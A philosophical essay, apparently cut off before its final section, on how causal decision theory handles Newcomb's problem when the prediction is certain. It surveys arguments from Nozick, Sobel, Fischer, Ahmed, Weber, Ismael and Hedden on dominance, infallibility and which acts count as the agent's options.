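# Causal decision theory and the choice against a perfect prediction

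## Newcomb's problem and the charge against causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an act is worth the expected value of what it would bring about, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which somebody has forecast the agent's choice. In most versions the forecast is only very reliable. If the agent is instead certain that it is right, CDT still has her compare her acts against the same fixed past, which pairs one of them with a forecast of the other. The comparison therefore seems to need a case that she is certain will not occur. Philosophers and amateurs dispute whether CDT really needs that case, and whether needing it would be a fault.

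### The boxes

The agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this, but not which forecast the predictor made. Nobody will touch the contents again before she chooses.

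The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) described a being whose forecast would "almost certainly" be correct. The dispute over impossible cases requires a stronger assumption, that the agent is certain the forecast is correct. Here, "perfect" describes a prediction that meets this assumption, though the word can also have stronger meanings.

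| | Forecast: one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast: two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 (mismatch: ruled out) |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 (mismatch: ruled out) | $1,000 |

Each row is an act the agent could choose. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out. The agent's credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Two of the cells, the mismatch cases, pair an act with a forecast of the other act. An agent who is certain that the forecast is correct gives these cases credence zero.

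Before she decides, she can give substantial credence both to taking one box and to taking two. She rules out a mismatch between her act and the prediction. One of the two acts is the contrary act, the one the predictor did not forecast, but she does not know which.

People have never agreed on what she should do. Many readers wrote in after Martin Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, and Nozick sorted their letters for a follow-up column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favored one box and 37 favored both. Five recommended some form of cheating, thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the existence of such a predictor would entail a contradiction. Professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's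 *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one.

### Two ways to value an act

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, so it depends on which probabilities are used.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival of CDT, values an act at the expected value of the world given the news that the agent performs it. If the prediction is perfect, news that she takes one box implies that the opaque box is full, and news that she takes both implies that it is empty. EDT therefore ignores the outcomes in which the prediction is wrong, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and recommends one box. It can also recommend one box when the predictor is fallible. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that, if money is all that counts, a predictor who is right with probability .5005 is good enough.

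Under CDT, an agent evaluates each act by what it would bring about. Neither act affects the forecast, which has already been made, so she uses the same credences about the contents of the opaque box to evaluate both acts. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever those credences are. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes the difference between CDT and evidential decision theory as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, with CDT favoring an act that does some good over one that is merely a good sign.

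CDT's verdict agrees with that of an older and simpler argument, the dominance argument. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. She gets $1,000 more by taking both in either case, so she should take both, and she does not need to know whether the opaque box is full.

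Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, as Weirich shows with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make him more likely to pass. Dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of what the agent does.

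In Gardner's column, Nozick offered a case to show that the relevant kind of independence is causal. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a leaning toward the scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic than a professional baseball player. But he reasons that choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father, and so that he will die early, and he therefore picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice has no effect on who his father was, even though it should change his beliefs about it.

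The gene example supports the causal reading of independence well, but Nozick himself warned that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one. The example also differs from a perfect prediction in an important way, because the gene only makes the scholarly life more likely. A son of T can still become an academic, and a son of S can still play baseball, so all four cells of the man's table describe things that might happen. When the prediction is perfect, two of the four cells describe things that cannot happen.

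### What the dominance argument compares

The dominance argument holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and compares the two rows within each column. In the first column it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, but the $1,001,000 is in a ruled-out cell. In the second it compares $1,000 with $0, but the $0 is in a ruled-out cell. If the agent is right to be certain, each column has one cell that might be actual and one mismatch that cannot be, so every comparison uses a ruled-out cell.

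In his column, Nozick also arranged the same four payoffs in a second table, with the states "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly" as the columns. Neither choice dominates in this table, since one-boxing pays more if the prediction is correct and two-boxing pays more if it is incorrect. A perfect prediction rules out the second state, leaving a choice between a million dollars and a thousand.

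A two-boxer who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to leave with $1,000. Nozick pointed this out to correct the many readers of Gardner who took the argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. She uses the ruled-out cell only for comparison, without hoping for a mismatch. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes her reasoning. A causal agent believes that the opaque box is already empty. To work out what one-boxing would get her, she imagines the world as it is up to the moment of choice, empty box included, and then imagines taking only that box and going home with $0. She gives this imagined outcome as her reason for taking both boxes, and it is a mismatch case because she one-boxes and finds the box empty.

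Defenders of CDT have answered this objection directly. Weirich considers theorists who hold that a completely reliable prediction reduces the problem to a choice between the million and the thousand, and he replies that they oversimplify. He argues, crediting Howard Sobel (1994), that an agent who takes one box is certain to get the million but still would have done better by taking both. The reply depends on the phrase "would have done better", which describes an agent who takes both boxes after a prediction that she would take one. The objection is that no such agent can exist. People who already accept the comparison will find the reply decisive, but it gives those who doubt the comparison no further reason to accept it.

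The ruled-out cells do not settle the matter against CDT, though. One of Gardner's correspondents, Robert Heppe, thought the situation equivalent to one in which the agent moves first and openly. The same two cells are ruled out in Heppe's version, because the other party fills the box after watching what the agent does. CDT then recommends taking one box, because the act now causes the contents. CDT can therefore give opposite verdicts on two problems that rule out the same combinations of act and state. A causal decision theorist will say that the theory is working as intended, because it matters why the cells are ruled out. The objector has to show that CDT is not entitled to consider those cells in the original problem.

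### The charge on LessWrong

An unusually direct version of such an objection appeared in 2013 in the comments beneath a *Decision Theory FAQ* on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality. The comment that opened the dispute said that the problem assumes both that the predictor, whom the forum calls Omega, is perfect and that the subject gets to choose after Omega has made the prediction. The commenter argued that these claims are either inconsistent or need some unstated addition such as backwards causation. If only the first claim holds, the subject is really submitting a program to an engineer who can test-run it as often as he likes, and she should submit one that takes one box. If only the second holds, she might as well be facing a predictor with a bug, whose forecast was about somebody else, and she should take both boxes. On this view, the paradox comes from mixing up two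 easy problems.

Another commenter in the thread directed the complaint at CDT itself, arguing that accepting Omega's power means accepting that one-boxers get the million. On this view, a CDT agent misses it only because she builds a false causal model, one that includes the incoherent idea of choosing something other than what the laws of physics make happen. The commenter did not claim to know whether CDT requires her to build such a model. A further commenter on the same side said more bluntly that the counterfactual in which the agent does the opposite of what Omega predicted does not exist, because it has probability zero. Nor could it exist in another branch of a multiverse, the commenter argued, since Omega's knowledge of the choice logically excludes it.

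Some participants then proposed a repair: treat the act and the forecast as a single variable, since they cannot differ. This reduces the table from four entries to two, and CDT applied to the shorter table recommends the choice that yields the million.

Of the three arguments in this objection, the appeal to probability zero is the weakest. A driver may be certain that she will not steer into the wall beside the road and still know what would happen if she did, and that knowledge is a large part of why she does not. The appeal to physics brings in determinism, which the problem leaves out. An agent can be certain of a forecast without holding any view about determinism, and Nozick had already pointed out in Gardner that predictable decisions do not logically imply determined ones. The claim about logic remains, and the driver example does not answer it. Her steering into the wall would contradict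 nothing else in the story, whereas the contrary act is inconsistent with the forecast and the stipulation that the forecast is correct. Imagining that act requires giving up one or the other, and the objector asks what justifies keeping the forecast and dropping the stipulation, as CDT does.

Without addressing this point, one participant answered the comment about the false causal model by defending the reality of the choice. The participant argued that if a person chooses according to her own preferences, her choice does not become an illusion because someone else knew those preferences and worked out the result beforehand. On this view, a decision is a process in her brain, and it can be both deterministic and real, as gravity is. Nozick had given a short version of this answer to the letters that called the problem inconsistent. He said their argument was hard to make work because "it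 appears to be the choices that are predicted".

This seems right as an answer to the worry about free will, but it does very little for CDT, which needs to evaluate the alternative as well as the choice. The replier volunteered that the less real the opposite choice is, the more real the actual one is, which concedes nearly all of the critic's point. The critic soon granted that the decision process is real, but still maintained that the feeling of having an alternative is inaccurate.

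The replier raised a stronger objection by asking whether the problem would change if Omega were right with probability 99.9999999999999%. The critic answered that it would not change dramatically. But at that figure the mismatch cases have a nonzero probability, so by the critic's own test the counterfactual exists, and CDT still recommends both boxes by the same comparison. The charge that CDT uses an impossible case applies only when the prediction is perfect, so anyone who thinks two-boxing is equally mistaken in both versions must have some other reason for thinking so. The older complaint against CDT, that one-boxers end up richer, applies to both versions.

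### Three questions

The people in the thread kept misunderstanding one another partly because "you can't choose what Omega didn't predict" can be used to deny several things at once. One is that the contrary act is an option, something the agent is in a position to do when she deliberates. Whether it is an option is a question about ability and about what deliberation presupposes. The defense of predictable choices bears on that question only indirectly, since a choice may be real even if it was the only one available.

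One can also deny that CDT should evaluate the contrary act. Whether it should depends on which acts the theory covers. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act he considers, what would happen if he performed it. This includes the contrary act if he considers it. If that act is not an option, perhaps the theory can ignore it, but an agent who does not know which act is the contrary one will have trouble knowing which to leave out.

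One could also deny that supposing the contrary act makes sense. But a supposition can make sense even when the act is not an option. A man with a broken leg can think clearly about what would have happened if he had run for the bus, though he was never able to run. It would be much worse for CDT if the contrary act were an option that the theory had to evaluate, but there were no coherent way to suppose it with the forecast held fixed. CDT would then be unable to assign the act a value.

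## What makes a prediction perfect

So far "perfect" has meant only that the agent is certain the forecast is right. Writers on Newcomb's problem use "perfect" and "infallible" for at least four different claims, and the rational choice under CDT depends on which claim is meant.

### Four claims about the predictor

The weakest claim is that the predictor has always been right. Writers often pose the problem roughly this way. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the being has "an excellent track record". Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines that he has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and that a Professor Laplace forecast every choice correctly. Such a record is strong evidence that the next forecast will be right, but it doesn't make that certain. The mathematician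 Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance at 20,001/20,002, or about 0.99995.

The certainty claim is that the agent is certain that this forecast of this choice is right. It describes her state of mind, so it can be true even if the predictor has no track record or her certainty is misplaced. Schwarz points out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that the problem does not need a real predictor, because an agent faces it if she believes that somebody has predicted her choice.

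The dependence claim is that the predictor would have been right whatever the agent did. If she takes one box, the predictor has forecast that she would, and if she had taken both, the predictor would have forecast that instead.

Finally, the determinist claim is that the forecast follows from the past and the laws of nature. The predictor knows enough about an earlier state of the world to calculate what the agent will do. This explains how the predictor gets the answer but does not settle what the predictor would have predicted if the agent had acted otherwise. That depends on whether the past or the laws would then have been different, which philosophers dispute.

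The certainty claim does not imply the dependence claim, though people easily infer the second from the first. Suppose a friend writes down a guess about how a coin will land, tosses the coin, and truthfully tells you that she guessed right, but not which side came up. You can now be certain that the guess matches the coin. But if the coin landed heads, you have no reason to think that she would have written "tails" had it landed tails. She would still have written "heads", and the guess would have been wrong.

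The coin also helps answer the LessWrong objector's remaining question, why CDT holds the forecast fixed but not the stipulation that it is correct. Whether a guess is correct depends on both the guess and the coin, so a correct guess would have been wrong if the coin had landed the other way and the slip had stayed the same. If the stipulation is only that the forecast is in fact correct, CDT can treat it in the same way. But if the stipulation is the dependence claim, it already specifies what would happen if she performed the contrary act, and CDT provides no justification for dropping it.

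### What CDT recommends when the forecast depends on the act

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT makes the difference easy to calculate. As Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, sets it out, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(A > O) × V(O)

Here O ranges over the possible outcomes, V(O) is the value of O, and Cr(A > O) is the agent's credence that O would result if she did A.

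If she accepts the dependence claim, she is certain that taking one box would get her $1,000,000 and that taking both would get her $1,000. Each act then has only one outcome, with a weight of 1, so CDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and recommends taking one box.

If she accepts only the certainty claim, the contents of the opaque box do not depend on what she does, and two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. Because she is certain that the forecast is right, her credence that the opaque box is full must equal her credence that she will take one box, but this does not change the $1,000 difference.

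The agent may also be unsure whether the contents depend on her act. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) models this as a game in which she thinks there is some probability that the being will observe her choice and then refill or empty the box accordingly. If it does, one-boxing gains her $999,000, and if it does not, one-boxing costs her $1,000. An agent who cares only about her expected winnings should therefore take one box once that probability reaches one in a thousand. In Weber's equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, the being always forecasts such an agent correctly, whether she takes one box or two. Its perfect accuracy therefore does not settle what she should do, which depends on how likely she thinks it is that her act affects the money.

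In Weber's game that effect is an ordinary causal one. CDT's recommendation is harder to determine if the forecast depends on the act in some other way. Leslie imagines a perfectly symmetrical universe in which a double on the other side copies his every movement. He admits that he does not cause his double to throw a stone, but holds that he can *ensure* it by throwing one himself, because if he were to throw, his double would. He calls this "quasi-causing". If Professor Laplace works from an accurate computer replica, Leslie thinks he can also quasi-cause the replica's earlier choice, so he leaves the thousand dollars. William Lane Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, defends one-boxing on similar grounds in a theological setting, where what God foreknew depends on what people will do.

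The philosopher Terence Horgan argued for one-boxing on different grounds, which Fischer (2001) describes in *Critical Notice*. Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem calls for backtracking, which means letting the past differ when we imagine a different present act. On that reading, if the chooser were to take one box, the predictor would have forecast it.

Causal decision theorists need not accept any of this. They normally hold the past fixed when they suppose an act, and it is hard to see how a past forecast could then vary with a present act unless the act influenced it. Howard Sobel made the causal requirement explicit. His conditional counts an outcome only if it is already so and would remain so, or if it would come about as a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz objects that this restriction either changes nothing or makes the weights add up to less than 1, which pulls the value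 of an act toward zero. The more general point does not depend on Sobel's formula. CDT recommends one box if the forecast depends on the act in the sense the theory uses, but anyone who gets that dependence by letting the past vary is proposing a different way of supposing acts.

### Sobel's line, and an error about necessity

Sobel (1988), in *Infallible predictors*, made a distinction similar to the one between certainty and dependence. In a passage that Weber quotes, the agent cannot "be sure that he cannot falsify the prediction whatever it is", where falsifying the prediction means doing something other than what was predicted. An agent who is certain that the prediction is right is certain that she *will not* falsify it, but she may still think that she *could*.

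In his review of Sobel's later book, *Puzzles for the Will* (1998), Fischer calls a predictor "inerrant" if it is never actually wrong, though it could be, and "infallible" if there is no possible world in which it is wrong. In the book, Sobel takes both boxes against an inerrant predictor, even when the agent is fully sure that somebody has already predicted whatever he does. Sobel thinks there is no decision to make against an infallible predictor. He compares the agent to a man who is sure that one of two doors is sealed shut. The man can wonder which door he will leave by, and hope that it is the one with the better prize behind it, but he cannot deliberate about which to use.

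Fischer agrees that an agent should take both boxes if the predictor is inerrant, but thinks she should take one if it is infallible. He holds that an agent can only do things that continue the actual past. If the predictor is merely inerrant, both acts could continue it, and the dominance argument works. If the predictor is infallible, only the predicted act can. Each column of the table then has only one row, so there are no acts to compare within a column and the dominance argument fails. The agent does not know which act is open to her, but she knows that she is far better off in the world where she takes one box, so Fischer thinks it rational to take one.

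Sobel replied that on Fischer's principle, whatever the agent does is the only thing she could have done, so it should count as rational by default. Fischer answers that she can still weigh the reasons for each act while she does not know which one she can perform. That may be so, but his reason for one-boxing does not come from CDT. He compares how well off she would be in two worlds with different pasts, though she can bring about at most one of them. An EDT agent makes much the same comparison. William Newcomb seems to have had a godlike predictor in mind. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls him saying that he would just take the opaque box, because "why fight a God-like being?"

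A predictor can be infallible even if its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's act. If we hold the forecast fixed, an infallible predictor leaves the agent with only one possible act. CDT recommends taking one box only if the forecast varies with the act, so that she has two possible acts and the predictor forecasts each correctly.

Talk of infallible predictors also invites a mistake about necessity. Compare these two statements:

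- Necessarily, if the predictor forecasts two-boxing, she takes both boxes.
- If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, then she necessarily takes both boxes.

If a predictor is infallible, it is necessarily true that if it forecast that an agent would take both boxes, she takes both. It does not follow that if it forecast this, she necessarily takes both. The error concerns the scope of "necessarily", which covers the whole conditional in the first statement but only its second half in the second. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it does not follow that a bachelor is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married and so not been a bachelor. The agent could likewise have taken one box, and the predictor would then have forecast that. Sobel found ambiguities of this kind in arguments for fatalism, the view that trivial truths about the future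 leave nobody free to act otherwise. Craig quotes Don Locke, a writer on Newcomb's problem, who infers from the predictor's infallibility that the act is fixed.

Fischer's argument avoids this mistake by adding a premise. The forecast is in the past, so it is the same in every world the agent can still bring about. If she takes both boxes in every possible world with that forecast, then she takes both in every world she can still bring about. The argument is valid, but it requires both a fixed past and an infallible predictor. A critic who starts only from the agent's certainty has not established that anything is necessary and cannot prove that her act is fixed, because she can be certain that the forecast matches her act while giving each act a credence of one half.

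### Raising the reliability to 1

Certainty can be treated as the top end of a scale of reliability. Let r be the probability that the forecast is right, and assume it is the same whichever act she performs. EDT values one-boxing at r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore better when r is above 0.5005, the threshold Gardner's correspondents worked out. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the figures for 99 percent reliability, $990,000 against $11,000, and the same formulas give the other rows here.

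| Reliability r | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | CDT advantage of both boxes | Credence in a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 | 0.4995 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.999999 | $999,999 | $1,001 | $1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |

EDT's recommendation changes at a predictor accuracy of 0.5005, barely above chance, while CDT's never changes. Between the last two rows of the table, the EDT value of one-boxing rises by a dollar, that of two-boxing falls by a dollar, and the CDT column stays the same. The only notable change is that the credence in a mismatch reaches zero.

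Nozick said little in 1969 about the limiting case of a perfect predictor. He thought one should take only the opaque box if the choice caused the forecast backward in time, or if the predictor saw the choice by looking into the future. In both cases the forecast depends on the act. For a predictor who examines the agent beforehand and applies a theory, he favored taking both boxes, but he described that predictor as only "almost certainly" right. *Newcomb's problem* lists him as a one-boxer in the limiting case. That is hard to reconcile with Sobel's correction, which Fischer accepts, that Nozick never explicitly discussed how inerrant and infallible predictors are related.

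In a note, Nozick discussed states that are not logically independent of the acts. His example, with dollar amounts in place of his letters, gives an agent two options. Option A pays $100 if she picks B and $1 if she picks A. Option B pays $50 if she picks A and $1 if she picks B. She will get $1 whichever she picks. But if she decides by tossing a fair coin, she might mechanically give each state a probability of one half. A would then seem to be worth $50.50 and B $25.50. Nozick noted that conditional probabilities correctly show that the options are worth the same.

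He therefore knew that impossible cells can ruin a calculation. But the example does not count against CDT, because its "states" are her own acts. Picking A makes it true that she picks A, so CDT also values each option at $1. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the state is a forecast made yesterday.

### Whether certainty should matter

Many people have thought that the last row of the table is special. Leslie reported in 1991 that it was "widely held" that knowing the professor never errs would settle the matter in favor of one box. Many people also thought that the slightest chance of an error was enough to justify taking both. Leslie rejected this threshold, since he would take one box even if the professor's computer failed 8 percent of the time. David Lewis, whose paper Leslie was answering, also rejected it, since he would take both boxes however reliable the prediction.

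Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues directly against the threshold. He defines an infallible predictor as one that is "certainly actually correct", which is the certainty claim. He argues that it is attractive but irrational to think that infallibility in this sense makes a difference, and he attributes the view to a well-documented cognitive illusion. His references include work by Maurice Allais and by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on choices under risk, which suggests that he has in mind the certainty effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the step from very probable to certain. In a standard illustration, people prefer a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $45, but many of them switch to the $45 when the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. An agent who maximizes expected utility would not switch, because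 dividing both chances by four does not change their ratio.

A threshold at certainty is hard to defend. Suppose there are a million forecasters, and the agent is certain that 999,999 of them are right about her and one is wrong. She draws one at random without learning which kind it is. Someone who believes in the threshold says that she should take one box if she knows her forecaster is right about her, but both boxes after the random draw.

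If she one-boxes against a sound forecaster because one-boxers end up $999,000 richer, that reason still applies after the draw. Weighted by the probability of drawing a sound forecaster, it is worth about $998,999, while the possibility of a faulty forecaster gives her a reason to take both boxes that is worth about $1. If she instead goes by what her act would cause, she should take both boxes after the draw, but she should also take both against a forecaster she knows to be sound. Whichever way she values the acts, she should make the same choice in both situations. She would have reason to choose differently only if she changed how she values acts exactly when the risk of error disappears.

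Probability zero is not the same as impossibility. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, each exact point has probability zero, and the dart still hits one of them. This answers the objection that a zero chance of error differs in kind from a very small one, because the agent can truthfully say that she might take both boxes and find the million when the predictor's accuracy is 0.999999, but not when it is 1. The objection has some force, since conditional probabilities, for instance, can become undefined when the condition has probability zero.

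More importantly, the reply misdescribes why a causal decision theorist takes both boxes when the prediction has a 0.999999 probability of being correct. As Nozick told Gardner's readers, she is not trying to outwit the predictor. She weights the extra $1,000 by her credence in each forecast, not by her credence in a mismatch between the forecast and her choice. If the tiny chance of a mismatch was never her reason, she does not lose a reason when that chance falls to zero. The reply could still succeed by showing that the comparison stops making sense at zero, but this would be a claim about what it means to suppose an act, and the size of the probability would not establish it.

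Ahmed's conclusion does not apply to Fischer's infallible predictor, who is right in every possible world. A predictor who could not have been wrong differs in more than probability from one who is almost certainly right, and the difference may well affect what the agent can do.

The popular intuition also has a basis that involves no illusion. Someone who hears that a forecast is certain to be right may reasonably wonder how anybody could guarantee that, and one answer is that the box's contents somehow respond to her choice. By Weber's calculation, a credence of only one in a thousand in that answer is enough to make one-boxing the better bet, under CDT too. But this reasoning is available only if the problem leaves that possibility open. If she is certain that nothing she does now affects the contents, then certainty about the forecast gives a causal decision theorist no reason to leave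 the $1,000 behind.

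## Whether the contrary act is an option for the agent

An agent facing Newcomb's boxes can take one box or both. "Acting against the forecast" describes one of these two acts rather than a third option, and which act it describes depends on a forecast she has not seen.

Schwarz describes a man who can press a button that may be a light switch. Because the man is not certain that it is, decision theory should consider what would happen if the button did something else. His option is therefore to press the button, not to turn on the light by pressing it. Similarly, "taking both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing" should not count as an option, because it includes a fact about the forecast that the agent does not know. If it were an option, she could choose to have $1,001,000.

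### An open act and a closed combination

The agent may therefore be free to take one box and free to take both, even though her choice cannot differ from the prediction. If the opaque box is full and she can take both boxes, we might infer that she can take both while it is full, which would contradict the predictor's perfection. That inference depends on the assumption that the box would still be full if she took both, which people who one-box against a perfect predictor often deny.

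Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, builds a case in which an agent can perform an act but cannot both perform it and get the mismatch payoff. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about moral responsibility, in which someone stands ready to interfere if a person is about to choose the wrong way. Jones votes by pressing a button, M for McCain or O for Obama. A chip in his brain detects a neural pattern that always precedes a decision to press M but does not always lead to one. If the chip detects the pattern, a man named Black makes Jones choose Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so Black never interferes. Defenders of Frankfurt's examples would say that Jones nevertheless had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

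Ahmed then changes what Black can do. If the chip only records, Jones regains the opportunity to vote for McCain. Suppose instead that Black would leave Jones alone but respond to the pattern by rigging the voting machine so that both buttons count for Obama. Then Jones can press M but cannot vote for McCain. Ahmed next replaces the votes with money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. M now corresponds to one-boxing. By the same reasoning, Jones can press M, but he cannot press M without getting the $1,000,000.

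Ahmed uses this case against a familiar defense of two-boxing, that two-boxers end up poorer only because they never had a chance at the million. If Jones could have pressed M, and could not have pressed it without getting the million, then he did have a chance at it. Ahmed claims this only for those who agree that Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the original voting case. A causal decision theorist can deny that Black does. The chip never detected the pattern, so Black never touched the machine. If Jones had pressed M with those facts held fixed, the machine would have recorded a vote for McCain. Denying this means letting the earlier brain state vary with the act, which is backtracking.

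### When the agent can see the forecast

In a variant of the problem, the large box is also transparent, so the agent sees whether it holds the million before she chooses. She then knows what the predictor predicted and which act would contradict it. If she sees the million and is still certain that the prediction is right, she must also be certain that she will take only that box. Her credence that she will take both boxes, which could have been one half in the opaque version, is now zero, yet nothing seems to prevent her from taking the other box as well.

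Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses counterpredictive devices, which take in a prediction of what they will do and do the opposite. Her simplest example is a box with a green light and a red one. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone who can program can write a deterministic program that behaves this way, so determinism doesn't rule out defying an announced prediction. A person who wants to be contrary can do it too.

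This creates a puzzle about Laplace's intelligence, which knows the whole state of a deterministic universe and calculates the future from it. It should be able to work out which light will flash, but if it has to tell the device its answer, the answer will be wrong. Ismael's solution has two parts. She first denies that determinism guarantees an infallible predictor inside the universe. However many past events a predictor knows about, Newton's laws allow for some further influence that would change the result. The predictor would therefore need to know that its list of events was complete, which nothing inside the universe can find out. In special relativity, the events that together settle what happens a moment from now include some that are too far away to have affected anything here yet.

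She also argues that an announced prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts. To get the answer right, the predictor has to predict its own prediction, and each time it revises the answer, it changes what the device will do. More knowledge or computing power does not help. The difficulty disappears if the predictor keeps its answer hidden, or if it only has to say how the device will respond to somebody else's prediction.

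Whether an announced forecast can be perfect therefore depends on the agent as well as the predictor. With transparent boxes, she might be disposed to respond in any of four ways.

| Disposition | If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | One box | One box | One-boxing |
| Always takes both | Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxing |
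| Complies | One box | Both boxes | Either |
| Defies | Both boxes | One box | Neither |

A sufficiently well-informed predictor can be right every time about the first three kinds of agent, but no one can announce a correct forecast to the fourth, the defiant agent. A perfect predictor that might meet a defiant agent must therefore be allowed to withhold its forecast.

An agent who follows CDT always takes both boxes, because she gets $1,000 more by doing so whether or not she sees the million. She is therefore not a counterpredictive device, and a perfect predictor shows her an empty box. If she does see the million, she is about to make the prediction wrong, which gives her an excellent reason to stop being certain that it is right.

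Defiant agents need to know the forecast to defy it, so an opaque box protects the predictor from them only if they cannot work out the forecast for themselves. Ismael mentions a version by Michael Scriven, whose 1965 paper drew many replies, in which the device has the predictor's information, simulates its calculation and then does the opposite. The outcome then depends partly on whether the device or the predictor calculates faster. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes more generally that if an agent is free to choose, her choice will not always be predictable, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she does not choose at random. The case of the red and green lights supports this for announced predictions but not for hidden ones.

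### Tests for an option

The discussion so far has relied heavily on the word "can", and philosophers disagree about what an agent must be able to do, or know, for something to be her option. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, approaches the question by asking what a theory of rational choice should rank. It would be wonderful news that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but no one can now choose to bring that about.

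The simplest test counts an act as an option if the agent is able to do it. Hedden's counterexample involves Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be better than turning back or looking for a crossing upstream. But the water is fast and reaches her thighs, and she seriously doubts that she would get across. Hedden thinks it is false that she ought to ford the creek. The expected utility of fording it is calculated on the assumption that she gets across, so it leaves out the danger of trying and failing. He also imagines Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires but cannot cross. On the ability test, the two women have different options, and neither can tell which options she has.

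Defining options by what the agent believes she can do fixes this, but a theory could then require an overconfident Twin Jane to do something impossible. Requiring the agent to know that she can do it avoids that result, but again gives different options to two women who believe the same things. Hedden concludes that options are decisions. Jane can decide to ford the creek, or decide to try, whether or not she would succeed. He draws on Michael Bratman's view that a person can make any decision unless she believes it would be ineffective.

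Hedden attributes the bare ability test to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, but Schwarz says this is a mistake. In one formulation, which Hedden quotes, Jeffrey describes an option as something the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". This already takes account of what the agent knows.

The tests give different results for a perfectly predicted agent.

| Test | Large box opaque | Million in view, forecast certainly right |
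|---|---|---|
| She is physically able to do it | Both acts | Both acts |
| She can do it given the actual past, with an infallible predictor | The predicted act only | One-boxing only |
| For all she knows, she will do it | Both acts | One-boxing only |
| She can decide to do it, on Bratman's condition | Both acts | Both acts |

The second row is Fischer's view of an infallible predictor. On this view, two agents have different options if they received different forecasts, even if they have the same beliefs and desires. Hedden objects to such a difference in the case of Jane and her twin. Fischer may be right about what each agent can do, but neither agent can use that fact in deciding.

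The agent's certainty that she will not take both transparent boxes does not make the last row wrong, because she can be certain of this without believing that she would fail if she decided to take both. Similarly, I can be certain that I will not shout in a library and still believe that I would succeed if I decided to.

Hedden's own account faces a problem that also comes from Frankfurt. If a demon watches someone's brain and will strike her down when she is about to make a certain decision, she is unable to make it, even though her beliefs and desires are no different. Everybody has a possible twin who has the same mind and is watched by such a demon. If the twin lacks the option, and people with the same mind must have the same options, then nobody has it. Hedden replies that requirements of rationality apply only to people whom no demon is disrupting. An agent who suspects a demon then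 gets no advice, and an agent who suspects that her act is predetermined might be in a similar position, unless she may assume that it isn't predetermined. Unlike the demon, a predictor who only makes a forecast resembles the chip that records Jones's brain activity and does nothing else. The chip leaves Jones with every opportunity he had before.

### Credences about one's own choice

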